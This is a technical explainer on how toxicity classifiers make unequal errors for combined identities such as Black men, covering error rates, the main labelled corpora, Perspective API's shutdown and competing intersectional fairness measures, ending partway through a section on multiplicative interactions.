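# Intersectional bias in toxicity classifiers: error gaps for combined identities such as Black men

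## Toxicity classifiers, their two kinds of error and combined identities

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates whether people would find a piece of text, such as a tweet or a news comment, toxic, abusive, offensive or hateful. Websites use these models to hide posts, warn writers before they publish and decide which posts human moderators see first. Intersectional bias in such a classifier is a pattern of mistakes about people who belong to two or more groups, such as Black men, that goes beyond what one would expect from its mistakes about Black people and about men separately.

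Classifiers differ in the label they predict. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) sets out the definition used by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the best-known classifier. It counts as toxic anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Other classifiers detect hate speech, a narrower category that doesn't include, for example, an insult to a stranger's cooking, even though such an insult may be toxic.

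### From labelled posts to a decision

A classifier learns from posts that people have already labelled. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built a simple one in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. Crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. At least three workers read each tweet, and the researchers used the majority label. They then converted each tweet into numbers representing the words and short phrases it contained, how readable it was, and how positive or negative its tone was. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights on those numbers that best reproduced the workers' labels. For a new tweet, the model computes a probability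 for each of the three classes and assigns the most probable class.

Later classifiers use neural networks that learn their own features, but they still depend on labels. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that reads text byte by byte and whose main output is a single number between 0 and 1. Perspective API is Jigsaw's free scoring service, and Jigsaw had 38 million human-labelled records for training the network. If annotators tend to mark one group's harmless posts as toxic, a model that imitates them well will do the same.

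Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a site acts on a comment. With a threshold of 0.7, the site flags a comment that scores 0.72 and lets through one that scores 0.68. An official plugin for the forum software Discourse let administrators set thresholds for warning a writer before posting and for sending a published post to moderators. Researchers also choose thresholds when they turn scores into labels. Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe ad hoc cut-offs such as 0.7 that many papers never reported.

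### The two kinds of error

Take 1,000 posts, invented for illustration, of which annotators marked 100 as toxic.

| | Classifier flags the post | Classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: toxic (100) | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| Annotators: not toxic (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic posts that the classifier flags, which in the table is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic posts that it fails to flag, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The FNR is one minus the true positive rate, here 70%. Both rates are shares of the posts that annotators labeled non-toxic or toxic, not of the posts that the classifier flagged. Of the 115 flagged posts, 45 (39%) are non-toxic, but the FPR is only 5% because non-toxic posts are much more common than toxic ones.

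A false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong, while a false negative leaves the person or group under attack unprotected. Davidson and colleagues report examples of both. Their classifier flagged a gay man's tweet as hateful or offensive when he was welcoming an openly queer actor in a leading role. It also failed to label as hate speech a tweet that called for deporting Chinese people from Los Angeles and bulldozing Chinatown. It missed 39% of the tweets that crowd workers had labelled hate speech and marked about 2% of the innocuous tweets as hateful.

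Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR, and lowering it does the opposite. A single threshold can also produce different error rates for two groups. Borkan and colleagues consider a model that gives all of one group's posts higher scores, whether harmless or toxic. If the shift is small, some threshold still separates harmless from toxic posts for everybody. If it is large, a threshold that suits the rest of the data produces false positives for that group. A large downward shift produces false negatives instead.

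Both rates measure disagreement with the annotators, and annotators make mistakes. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a check of 597 test posts on which a model disagreed with the human label. Two researchers experienced in hate speech detection reread the posts and judged 335 problematic, including some labelled "normal" that contained derogatory language about a group. The check covered only disagreements, so it missed any posts that both the model and the annotators got wrong. If annotators misjudge one group more than others, a model that copies their mistakes will look accurate on the posts where it does harm.

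### Combined identities

The idea of studying combined identities comes from American discrimination law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, discussed *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off the newest workers in a recession. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women (white women) throughout. It dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another case, and refused to consider race and sex together. Crenshaw called this separate treatment of race and sex a "single-axis framework", under which the law protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

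An audit of a classifier can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that Black men, Black women, white men and white women each write the same number of harmless posts. The classifier wrongly flags 12% of those by Black men and by white women, and 4% of those by Black women and by white men. The FPR is then 8% for Black authors, white authors, men and women alike. An auditor who checks race and then gender finds no gap, although Black men face three times the error rate of white men. Real rates will seldom cancel exactly. More often, a high rate for Black men and a lower one for Black women will average to a rate for Black authors that is accurate for neither group.

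Splitting the data into combined groups can leave too few examples to establish a disparity. Crenshaw found this problem in the court case *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, where the plaintiff had to argue from statistics on Black women alone, and too few of them held the relevant jobs. Auditors have the same problem when a combined group contributes only a handful of posts.

Crenshaw wrote about Black women, but which combination of identities fares worst depends on what is being judged. Black men are a natural group to examine when the judgment is about hostility. Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, cite social science research on media that portray Black men as threatening, hateful and presumptively criminal, and on how these portrayals influence police encounters and policy preferences. An annotator who has absorbed this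 stereotype might see a threat in a Black man's post but not in the same words from a Black woman or a white man. Kim and colleagues looked for that pattern in the human labels of one Twitter corpus and found it for the label "hateful", though the effect was small and the identities were inferred.

### Who wrote the post and whom it mentions

The phrase "errors for Black men" has two meanings, and results about one do not carry over to the other.

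Author identity is the group the writer belongs to, or the group researchers infer the writer belongs to. Suppose a Black man posts, "He be working late Fridays, so don't wait up." If a classifier flags the post as toxic, the error restricts a Black man's speech, even though the post mentions no group.

The mentioned identity is the group a post talks about or attacks, whoever wrote it. Suppose a white woman posts, "Black men deserve doctors who listen to them." If a classifier flags the post, it silences her and removes a remark made on behalf of Black men. For false negatives, the mentioned group usually matters more than the author's group, because an unflagged attack on Black men hurts them regardless of who wrote it.

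The first example is in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own regular grammar. For example, "he be working" means that he habitually works, not that he is working now. Researchers compare AAE with Standard American English (SAE). They rarely know the race of a post's author, so they often use AAE as a proxy for it. The proxy is rough because many Black Americans write online in SAE and some people who are not Black use features of AAE. Kim and colleagues stress that they classified the language of tweets, not the identities of the writers.

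The likely causes of error also differ. Errors tied to author identity probably come from dialect and in-group vocabulary. Many tweets that Davidson and colleagues' model misclassified as hate speech contained a form of a racial slur that some African Americans use in everyday talk. Errors tied to mentioned identity probably arise because group names such as "gay" and "Muslim" occur so often in attacks that a model can come to treat them as evidence of toxicity. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier correctly judged only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people, an FPR of 56%. That figure does not measure how the classifier treats Black writers.

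### Four corpora

Research on these gaps repeatedly uses four collections of labelled posts, none of which records the writers' race or gender.

*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 80,000 tweets labelled as abusive, hateful, normal or spam, with five judgments per tweet. Of the annotators, 48% came from Venezuela and only 9.8% from the United States, which makes it harder to explain the labels by American stereotypes. Kim and colleagues used a larger release of 99,996 tweets, 8,045 of them duplicates.

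The Davidson corpus contains 24,802 labelled tweets, each with at least one Hatebase term. By majority vote, annotators labelled about 76% of them offensive, 5% hate speech and the rest neither. Error rates on such a sample may differ from those on ordinary tweets.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) introduced HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. A post can have two targets, such as women and Africans, so the dataset allows some study of combined identities mentioned in posts.

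Civil Comments consists of nearly two million comments from English-language news sites, written between 2015 and 2017. Its publishers released it when the Civil Comments platform closed. About ten people rated each comment, and the label is the share of them who called it toxic. For some 450,000 comments, annotators also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" (quoted in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). These tags record which identities a comment mentions, but they are easy to misread. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for example, describes them as marking comments that disclose "aspects of personal identity".

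The usual benchmark version, from *WILDS* (2020), scores a model on 16 groups, which pair each of eight identities mentioned in comments with a toxic or non-toxic label. A comment about Black men counts towards a Black group and a male group, but there is no separate group for Black men. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses this scheme.

### The systems in use

Perspective API was the standard tool for years. Sites and researchers sent it text and received scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as AI capabilities have evolved, and says it will not directly help users migrate.

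The closure matters because so much research relied on this one service. Hartmann and colleagues count 241 papers that use or study it. They report that it over-flagged AAE and reclaimed slurs and also missed hate against marginalised groups, so both kinds of error affected the same communities. Audits of the service were hard to repeat even while it ran. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it and published no version number, so two audits a year apart may have tested different models. Jigsaw also did not document who its annotators were or what instructions they had, so outsiders could measure a disparity but could not trace its cause.

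To preserve some of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues collected them for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released them. The archive covers Civil Comments, the Davidson corpus and HateXplain. Anyone can still join the scores to the human labels and compute an FPR or FNR at any threshold. But the scores come from the service in mid-2026, not from the models that earlier audits tested. The archive does not list the Founta corpus, and after the shutdown nobody can run the simplest experiment, changing "Black men" to "white men" in a sentence and comparing the two scores. Hartmann and colleagues qualify their own criticism by noting that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

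Its successors include general language models that receive a written policy and a post and judge whether the post breaks the policy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys the move to these models from classifiers trained on one set of labels. Guardrail models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that developers have trained further for this task, often to check what users type into a chatbot and what it answers. Large models are slow and expensive to run on every post, so platforms tend to use a small classifier for most posts and a large model for doubtful cases. Discourse now points its customers to a triage feature in its own AI plugin.

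With these systems, whoever writes the prompt defines toxicity. Kath and colleagues describe research in which the same model classified an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. They also report that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, both long superseded, over-predicted abuse, while some other models of that period under-predicted it. An auditor can compute the FPR and FNR of a prompted model exactly as in the table above, but the figures hold only for that model with that prompt, so a published audit has to specify both the model and the prompt.

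## How error gaps for combined identities are measured

Imagine a forum where Black men, Black women, white men and white women each write 900 harmless posts and 100 toxic ones, and a classifier makes these errors:

| Authors | Harmless posts flagged | FPR | Toxic posts missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 180 of 900 | 20% | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Black women | 36 of 900 | 4% | 35 of 100 | 35% |
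| White men | 36 of 900 | 4% | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| White women | 180 of 900 | 20% | 15 of 100 | 15% |

Black authors as a whole have an FPR of 12%, the average of 20% for Black men and 4% for Black women. The FPR is also 12% for white authors as a whole, for all men and for all women, and the FNR is 25% for all four groups. Separate audits of race and gender therefore find no gap, although the FPR for Black men is 16 percentage points higher than that for Black women or white men.

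Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this pattern in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to suit one party, and here too the result depends on where someone draws the boundaries between groups. The researchers found such violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data.

Once an auditor has the error rates of the combined groups, there are many ways to turn them into a single number. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, collected 26 measures from a survey of 146 papers and fitted 22 of them into one scheme. The measures differ mainly in what they compute for each group, what they compare it with and how they combine the comparisons. These choices matter a good deal, as the forum shows. (The forum's groups are authors, but the same arithmetic works for the groups that posts mention.)

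### Differences between groups

The simplest measure is the pairwise gap, one group's rate minus another's:

FPR gap = FPR(a) − FPR(b)

FNR gap = FNR(a) − FNR(b)

The FPR gap between Black men and white men is +16 points, and the FNR gap is −20 points. Both gaps are zero between Black men and white women. Four groups make six pairs, so an auditor who wants one figure has to report either the largest absolute FPR gap (16 points) or the average (10.7 points). Many published pairwise measures don't require this choice because their designers had only two groups in mind, usually men and women or white and non-white people.

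The alternative is to compare every group with a common baseline. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, did this for a Jigsaw model that gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They built 77,000 test sentences by inserting identity terms into templates, half of them toxic, and computed the error rates for each term. Their two equality differences add up the distances from the overall rates:

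False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR(t)|

The sum runs over all terms t. With the forum's four combined groups in place of terms, each FPR is 8 points from the overall 12%, so the false positive sum is 32 points. The false negative sum is 40 points. If the auditor uses Black, white, male and female authors as the four groups instead, both sums are zero. The sums also tend to grow with the number of groups, so a total over four groups can't be compared with a total over Dixon and colleagues' 50 or so terms.

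Variants of this measure are still in use. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) applies one to hate speech detection, but measures each group's distance from the unweighted average of the group rates instead of the rate over all posts. The two baselines are equal when the groups are the same size, as on the forum. Otherwise, larger groups count for more in the overall rate.

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, divide by the number of groups and also report the worst case. They work with true positive rates, but the formulas carry over to the FPR:

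Average violation = (1/number of groups) × Σ |FPR(g) − FPR|

Maximum violation = the largest |FPR(g) − FPR|

The groups measured include single-attribute groups as well as combined ones, so the forum has eight. The four combined groups each deviate by 8 points and the four single-attribute groups don't deviate, so the average violation is 4 points and the maximum is 8. Dropping the single-attribute groups would double the average without any change in the classifier.

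The choice of baseline can double a reported gap. The false positive rate for Black men is 8 percentage points above the rate for all authors, 10.7 above the rate for everyone else and 16 above the rate for white men. All three figures are correct, so a reported gap means little unless the auditor names the baseline.

### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's deviation by its size. For false positives, their condition is that every group g in a chosen collection satisfies

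share(g) × |FPR(g) − FPR| ≤ γ

where share(g) is the proportion of all posts that are both harmless and from group g, and γ (gamma) is the tolerance. Black men wrote 900 of the forum's 4,000 posts as harmless posts, so their figure is 0.225 × 0.08 = 0.018. The other combined groups have the same figure, and the single-attribute groups have zero. The classifier passes if the auditor tolerates 0.02 and fails at 0.01.

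The weight is used because a group with a dozen posts can have an extreme error rate by chance. Kearns and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the weighted quantity can be estimated accurately for a whole collection of groups at once.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that weighting by group size reduces the influence of the groups that intersectional analysis is meant to protect. In their illustration, which uses rates of positive labels rather than error rates, a majority receives the positive label with probability 0.8 and a minority with probability 0.1. The measure is 0.175 when the minority is half the population but about 0.007 when it is 1%, although its members are treated the same in both cases. On a census dataset, they also found that the measure tended to rise with group size, so small groups were unlikely to determine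 the result.

Both sides have a point. The weighted measure gives a reasonable idea of how much wrongful flagging a disparity accounts for across a site, but it is a poor guide to what a Black man can expect on a site where few Black men post. Foulds and colleagues concede that simply removing the weight would protect small groups but lose the statistical guarantees.

### Ratios and differential fairness

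A gap between 1% and 5% is smaller in points than a gap between 40% and 50%, but far larger in proportion. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, therefore divide the lowest group rate by the highest:

Worst-case ratio = min FPR(g) / max FPR(g)

A ratio of 1 means equality. The forum's ratio is 4/20, or 0.2. For comparison, the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

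Ghosh and colleagues applied the ratio to a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam. A false negative here is a person who passed although the model predicted failure. The false negative rate was 2.6% for non-white and 1.0% for white candidates, and 1.7% for men and 0.6% for women. For race and gender together, it ranged from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of just under 0.04, compared with 0.40 for race alone and 0.36 for gender alone. Part of the drop comes from splitting "non-white" into Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, not from adding gender.

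Ratios are also weak because they depend on whether one counts errors or successes. Among people who passed, the same model correctly recognised 93.5% of Black men and 99.8% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.94, which looks close to fair. On the forum, the ratio of false positive rates is 0.2, but the ratio for harmless posts correctly left alone is 80/96, or 0.83, just over the four-fifths threshold. When errors are rare, the ratio of error rates is more sensitive, so a vendor who wants a good result would report the ratio of success rates.

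Differential fairness, the definition that Foulds and colleagues propose, is a ratio measure on a logarithmic scale. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every possible outcome y and every pair of combined groups a and b,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | a) / P(y | b) ≤ e^ε

The classifier's score is the smallest ε (epsilon) for which this holds. A score of zero means that all groups have identical outcome rates, and the four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The outcomes are the classifier's decisions, whether or not they are correct. On the forum, the classifier flags 265 of the 1,000 posts by Black men (180 harmless, 85 toxic) and 101 of the 1,000 by Black women (36 harmless, 65 toxic). The natural logarithm of 265/101 is 0.96. This is larger than the corresponding figure for unflagged posts, so ε is 0.96.

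*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) adapts the definition to errors. The false positive rate version compares groups' chances of being flagged among harmless posts only, which gives the forum an ε of ln(20/4) = 1.61. For the true positive rate, ε is ln(85/65) = 0.27. If a classifier has to satisfy both conditions, its ε is the larger of the two, here 1.61.

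Morina and colleagues also prove that a bound on ε for the combined groups holds for single-attribute groups. The FPR for Black authors, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for Black men and Black women, so it must fall between them. An auditor who finds small gaps between the combined groups therefore knows that the gaps for race and gender separately are also small. The reverse does not hold, since ε on the forum is 0 for race and 0 for gender but 1.61 for the two together.

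A practical difficulty arises when a small group has no false positives at all, because the ratio then involves a division by zero. The usual repair is to add small constants α and β to the counts:

estimated rate = (flagged + α) / (total + α + β)

When a group is small, ε can depend heavily on the smoothing constants α and β. For example, a small group might have no flagged posts among 20 harmless ones, while a large group has an FPR of 20%. With α = β = 1, the small group's estimated rate is 4.5% and ε is about 1.5. With α = β = 0.1, the rate is 0.5% and ε is about 3.7. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) argues that with many protected attributes, the smoothing constant determines the value of the measure, which becomes uninformative.

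### Measures that need no threshold

Every figure so far depends on the choice of threshold. Dixon and colleagues chose the one at which the FPR and FNR on ordinary comments were equal, but a website may well choose another. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots a toxicity model's FPR for AAE and SAE posts at every threshold. The FPR is higher for AAE posts except at the extremes, where a model flags everything or nothing, but the size of the gap varies with the threshold.

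The standard way to avoid choosing a score threshold is to use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every toxic post above every harmless post, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

Computing the AUC separately for each group can miss bias. Dixon and colleagues simulated a model that gives much higher scores to all comments containing the word "short", whether toxic or not. Within the "short" comments, the toxic ones still scored higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC was 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The AUC fell to 0.79 only when they pooled the three sets, because harmless "short" comments now outscored toxic "tall" and "average" comments.

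Borkan and colleagues turned this observation into three measures. Each measure uses harmless and toxic posts from a group or from the background (the rest of the data).

| Measure | Harmless posts from | Toxic posts from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The model separates toxic from harmless posts poorly within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the group | the background | The group's harmless posts score too high, so false positives are likely |
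| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the background | the group | The group's toxic posts score too low, so false negatives are likely |

These measures don't change merely because one group has a larger share of toxic posts, but they don't prevent gerrymandering. If the scores on the forum follow the same pattern as the errors, the AUCs for Black authors and white authors are identical, and the auditor has to measure Black men as a separate group to detect a gap.

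AUC metrics can also hide large gaps in actual decisions. Consider a model whose scores for harmless posts by Black men are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, while all other harmless posts score between 0.1 and 0.3 and all toxic posts score above 0.8. Every AUC is a perfect 1. A site that flags posts scoring above 0.7 makes no errors, but one that flags posts scoring above 0.5 flags about half of the harmless posts by Black men and no harmless posts by anyone else.

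Borkan and colleagues were aware of this and added the average equality gap, which compares harmless posts with harmless posts and toxic with toxic:

Average equality gap = 1/2 − P(background post scores higher than group post)

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that the group's posts tend to score higher than the background's. It can reveal bias that BPSN AUC misses. Between the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, the BPSN AUC on template sentences containing the word "black" rose from 0.99 to a perfect 1.0. But the gap for harmless sentences also rose, from 0.26 to 0.32, so a harmless sentence with "black" outscored other harmless sentences about 82% of the time in the sixth version. The gap is close to zero, however, when a group's scores are more spread out than the background's but centred on the same point, even though some thresholds will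 treat the group worse.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found that giving rare groups extra weight in training improved ranking but worsened decisions for Civil Comments posts that mention Black people. Compared with normal training, the extra weight raised the BPSN AUC for these comments from 0.764 to 0.822. At a threshold of 0.5, however, their excess error rate relative to comments that mention no identity grew from 16.7 to 22.8 points. The test set had only 146 such comments, so the estimate of the error gap is rough. Scores for comments mentioning white people suggest how ranking can improve while decisions get worse. The average score of harmless comments in this group fell from 0.21 to 0.13 under the reweighted model, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%.

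Surana assigns each comment only to the first identity it mentions, so this evaluation has no group for Black men either.

### Searching many groups

The number of groups grows quickly as an auditor adds attributes. Subramanian and colleagues used a Twitter hate speech dataset with four binary attributes for each author (gender, age, location and race). Treating the attributes separately gives 2 × 4 = 8 groups, while specifying all four at once gives 2⁴ = 16. Other groups specify two or three attributes, such as Black men of any age and location. Each attribute can take either of its two values or be left unspecified, so there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Excluding the one that leaves all four unspecified, and therefore includes everyone, leaves 80 overlapping groups.

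The difficulty in checking 80 groups is the shortage of data, since the computation is quick. The test set had about 5,000 tweets, or about 300 for each of the 16 full combinations if spread evenly, and only the hateful tweets count towards a true positive rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that even bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, are unreliable for extremely small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses a measure that counts a group's disparity only where it can be distinguished from sampling noise.

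Computation also becomes a problem with more attributes. Eighteen binary attributes would produce over 387 million groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group with a deviating FPR is essentially the problem of predicting which harmless posts the classifier flags from their writers' protected attributes. If some rule beats guessing, either the rule or its opposite picks out a group with an unusual rate. Learning the best such rule is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes, so no known fast algorithm is guaranteed to find every violation. Ordinary learning methods often do well in practice, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

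The collection of groups also needs some limit in principle, because an auditor who may define groups after seeing the errors can always find one with an extreme error rate. For example, any classifier that flags some harmless posts has an FPR of 100% on the group "harmless posts that it flagged".

Conditional Bias Scan is a search method designed for this purpose. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, start from one protected class and look for the subgroup within it that fares worst compared with its counterpart outside. A search for excess false positives among Black authors would go as follows:

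1. Keep only the harmless posts, and record for each whether the classifier flagged it.
2. Estimate for each post by a Black author how likely a flag would be if race made no difference. The estimate comes from posts by other authors, with more weight on those whose remaining attributes resemble the Black authors'.
3. Look for the subgroup whose actual flags most exceed these expectations.
4. Test whether an excess of that size could be luck, by comparing it with the largest excesses that the same search finds when there is no bias.

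In step 3, the method gives each candidate subgroup a score, which is the largest value over q of

Σ [flag × ln q − ln(1 + p(q − 1))]

Here flag is 1 for a flagged post and 0 otherwise, p is the expected probability from step 2, and q is the factor by which the actual odds of a flag exceed the expected odds. On the forum, the expected rate for Black men is 4% (the rate for white men) and the actual rate is 20%, so q is 6 and the score is about 158. Black authors as a whole score zero because the excess of flags for Black men and the shortfall for Black women cancel out. The scan therefore returns Black men, even though no one singled out gender beforehand.

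The method avoids checking every subgroup by working on one attribute at a time. It holds the others fixed, finds the highest-scoring set of values for that attribute, then moves to another attribute and continues until the score stops rising. An attribute with ten values has 1,023 non-empty sets, but because of a mathematical property of the score, the method needs to evaluate only ten. The search can stop at a subgroup that scores higher than similar subgroups but not the highest overall, so it restarts from several random points. The final test is needed because the largest of many thousands of excesses will seem large even when the classifier is fair.

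Boxer and colleagues planted biases in 100 partly synthetic datasets and report that their scan located the biases considerably more accurately than the auditing tool based on Kearns and colleagues' work, which assumes a linear relationship between attributes and errors. The data came from COMPAS, a pre-trial risk assessment tool, and the result may not carry over to toxicity data, where an auditor usually has few attributes and has to infer them. With race and gender alone, a table of all the groups is enough. A scan becomes useful when the auditor adds attributes such as topic, platform and post length. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes another measure for intersectional groups and describes scans as complementary to it because they search for the most anomalous group rather than measure a distance between distributions.

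### Where the measures disagree

A classifier can flag comments about two groups equally often and still have high error rates. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 language models, most of them old, on 2,000 Civil Comments prompts, half mentioning Black people and half white people. It counts a model as fair if the model labels the two halves toxic equally often. OPT-66B had a gap of only 0.2 points, but its accuracy was 29.5%. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, a model that labeled every comment toxic would be about as accurate, and its false positive rate would be 100% for both groups. Another model, with twice the accuracy of OPT-66B, had a gap of 7.4 points.

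Flag rates can also differ between groups when error rates are the same. In Civil Comments, annotators labeled 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mention gay people. A classifier with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 30% for every group would flag about 10% of comments overall and 23% of comments mentioning gay people. Whether that difference is a bias depends on whether one trusts the labels. Foulds and colleagues defend comparing outcomes, arguing that recorded differences between groups often reflect injustice. Comparing flag rates is also practical because it requires no labels. But some of the comments about gay people really are attacks on them, and equalizing the flag rates would mean leaving more of those attacks up.

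False positive and false negative gaps often go in opposite directions. On the forum, the classifier wrongly flags a larger share of Black men's non-toxic posts and misses a larger share of Black women's toxic posts. A classifier that gives higher scores to everything Black men write would produce this pattern. Combining the two errors into one accuracy figure makes the result depend on the share of posts that are toxic. With each group's FPR and FNR held constant, if 10% of posts are toxic, the classifier is wrong about 19.5% of posts by Black men and 7.1% of those by Black women. If 44% were toxic, the two figures would be equal. At 80%, close to the share of offensive or hateful tweets in the Davidson corpus, they would be 16% and 29%, and the classifier would appear to be worse for Black women.

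The FPR depends on which harmless posts are in the test set. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) notes that how the evaluation data are sampled or generated leaves "significant wiggle room" in the result. For example, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports a test in which the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers compared the same sentences with only the identity changed, GLM's excess FPR for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Differences in false negatives largely remained under the same control. Both FPR comparisons are valid, but the first includes a kind of speech that occurs more in some communities,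 while the second isolates the effect of the group's name.

Different summaries of the same rates can also rank classifiers differently. Subramanian and colleagues' unmodified hate speech model had an average violation of 10 points and a maximum of 34. Among their modified models, the one with the lowest average did not have the lowest maximum. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) point out in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* that measures based on the highest and lowest rates leave out the groups in between. For example, true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80% give the same 70-point difference as rates of 10%, 60% and 80%.

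Their more serious objection is that nearly all of these measures are symmetric, so swapping the labels "Black female" and "white male" in the data leaves the score unchanged. On the forum, if Black women and white men had the 20% FPR and Black men and white women had the 4%, the equality difference, the violations, the weighted measure, the worst-case ratio and ε would all stay the same. Symmetry is mathematically appealing, but it means these measures can't show whether a classifier adds to an existing disadvantage, because they ignore which groups have the higher error rate.

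Wang and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting each group's rank. In an experiment on predicting income from census data, four of five fairness methods reduced the largest difference in true positive rates from 13.9 points to between 2.8 and 6.7. But under every method, the group with the most high earners in the data still ranked above the group with the fewest, on average. A small difference that always disadvantages the same group can add up when that group is judged by many such classifiers. Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing the results for every subgroup before a system is used, which for race and gender on the forum means a table with four rows.

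## Telling an interaction from two separate biases

Black men may have the highest false positive rate simply because the classifier makes more errors for Black authors and more errors for men, and both biases affect them. Or their rate may be higher than those two biases together would produce, an excess that statisticians call an interaction. Unlike the gap measures, a table with a row for each combination of race and gender can also show which is the case.

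Suppose that a classifier has these FPRs:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5% | 8% |
| Black | 12% | 15% |

Black men fare worst, and an auditor might report an intersectional bias because their rate is above those for Black women and white men. But nothing in the table is specific to Black men. Among women, the rate for Black authors is 7 points higher than for white authors. Among white authors, the rate for men is 3 points higher than for women. Adding both differences to the 5% for white women gives 15%, which is exactly the rate for Black men:

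Additive prediction = FPR(Black women) + FPR(white men) − FPR(white women) = 12 + 8 − 5 = 15%

The subtraction is needed because the 12% and the 8% each include the 5% baseline, which should count only once. The additive interaction is the actual rate minus this prediction, so here it is zero. If the rate for Black men were 22%, the interaction would be 7 points, and if it were 13%, the interaction would be −2 points. Black men have the highest rate of the four groups in all three cases, but only at 22% is their rate higher than the two separate biases would produce together.

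The weaker test, which looks for a group with a higher error rate than each of its parts, can also miss an interaction. Suppose the error rates are 8% for white women, 5% for white men and 15% for Black women. The additive prediction for Black men is 12%. An actual rate of 14% would be 2 points above that prediction, but the weaker test would miss the interaction because the rate for Black women is even higher.

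A purely additive gap still harms people. The classifier in the table flags 150 of every 1,000 harmless posts by Black men, compared with 50 of every 1,000 by white women. The distinction between an additive gap and an interaction matters more for repairing the classifier. Suppose developers remove the 7-point bias that Black women face, and the rate for Black men falls by the same amount. In the additive case, it falls from 15% to 8%, the same as the rate for white men. If it started at 22%, it falls only to 15%, leaving a 7-point gap between Black and white men that studying Black women would not reveal.

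### The verdict depends on the scale

Biases can also combine by multiplication. In the table, the rate for Black women is 2.4 times that for white women, and the rate for white men is 1.6 times that for white women. Multiplying gives a different prediction for Black men:

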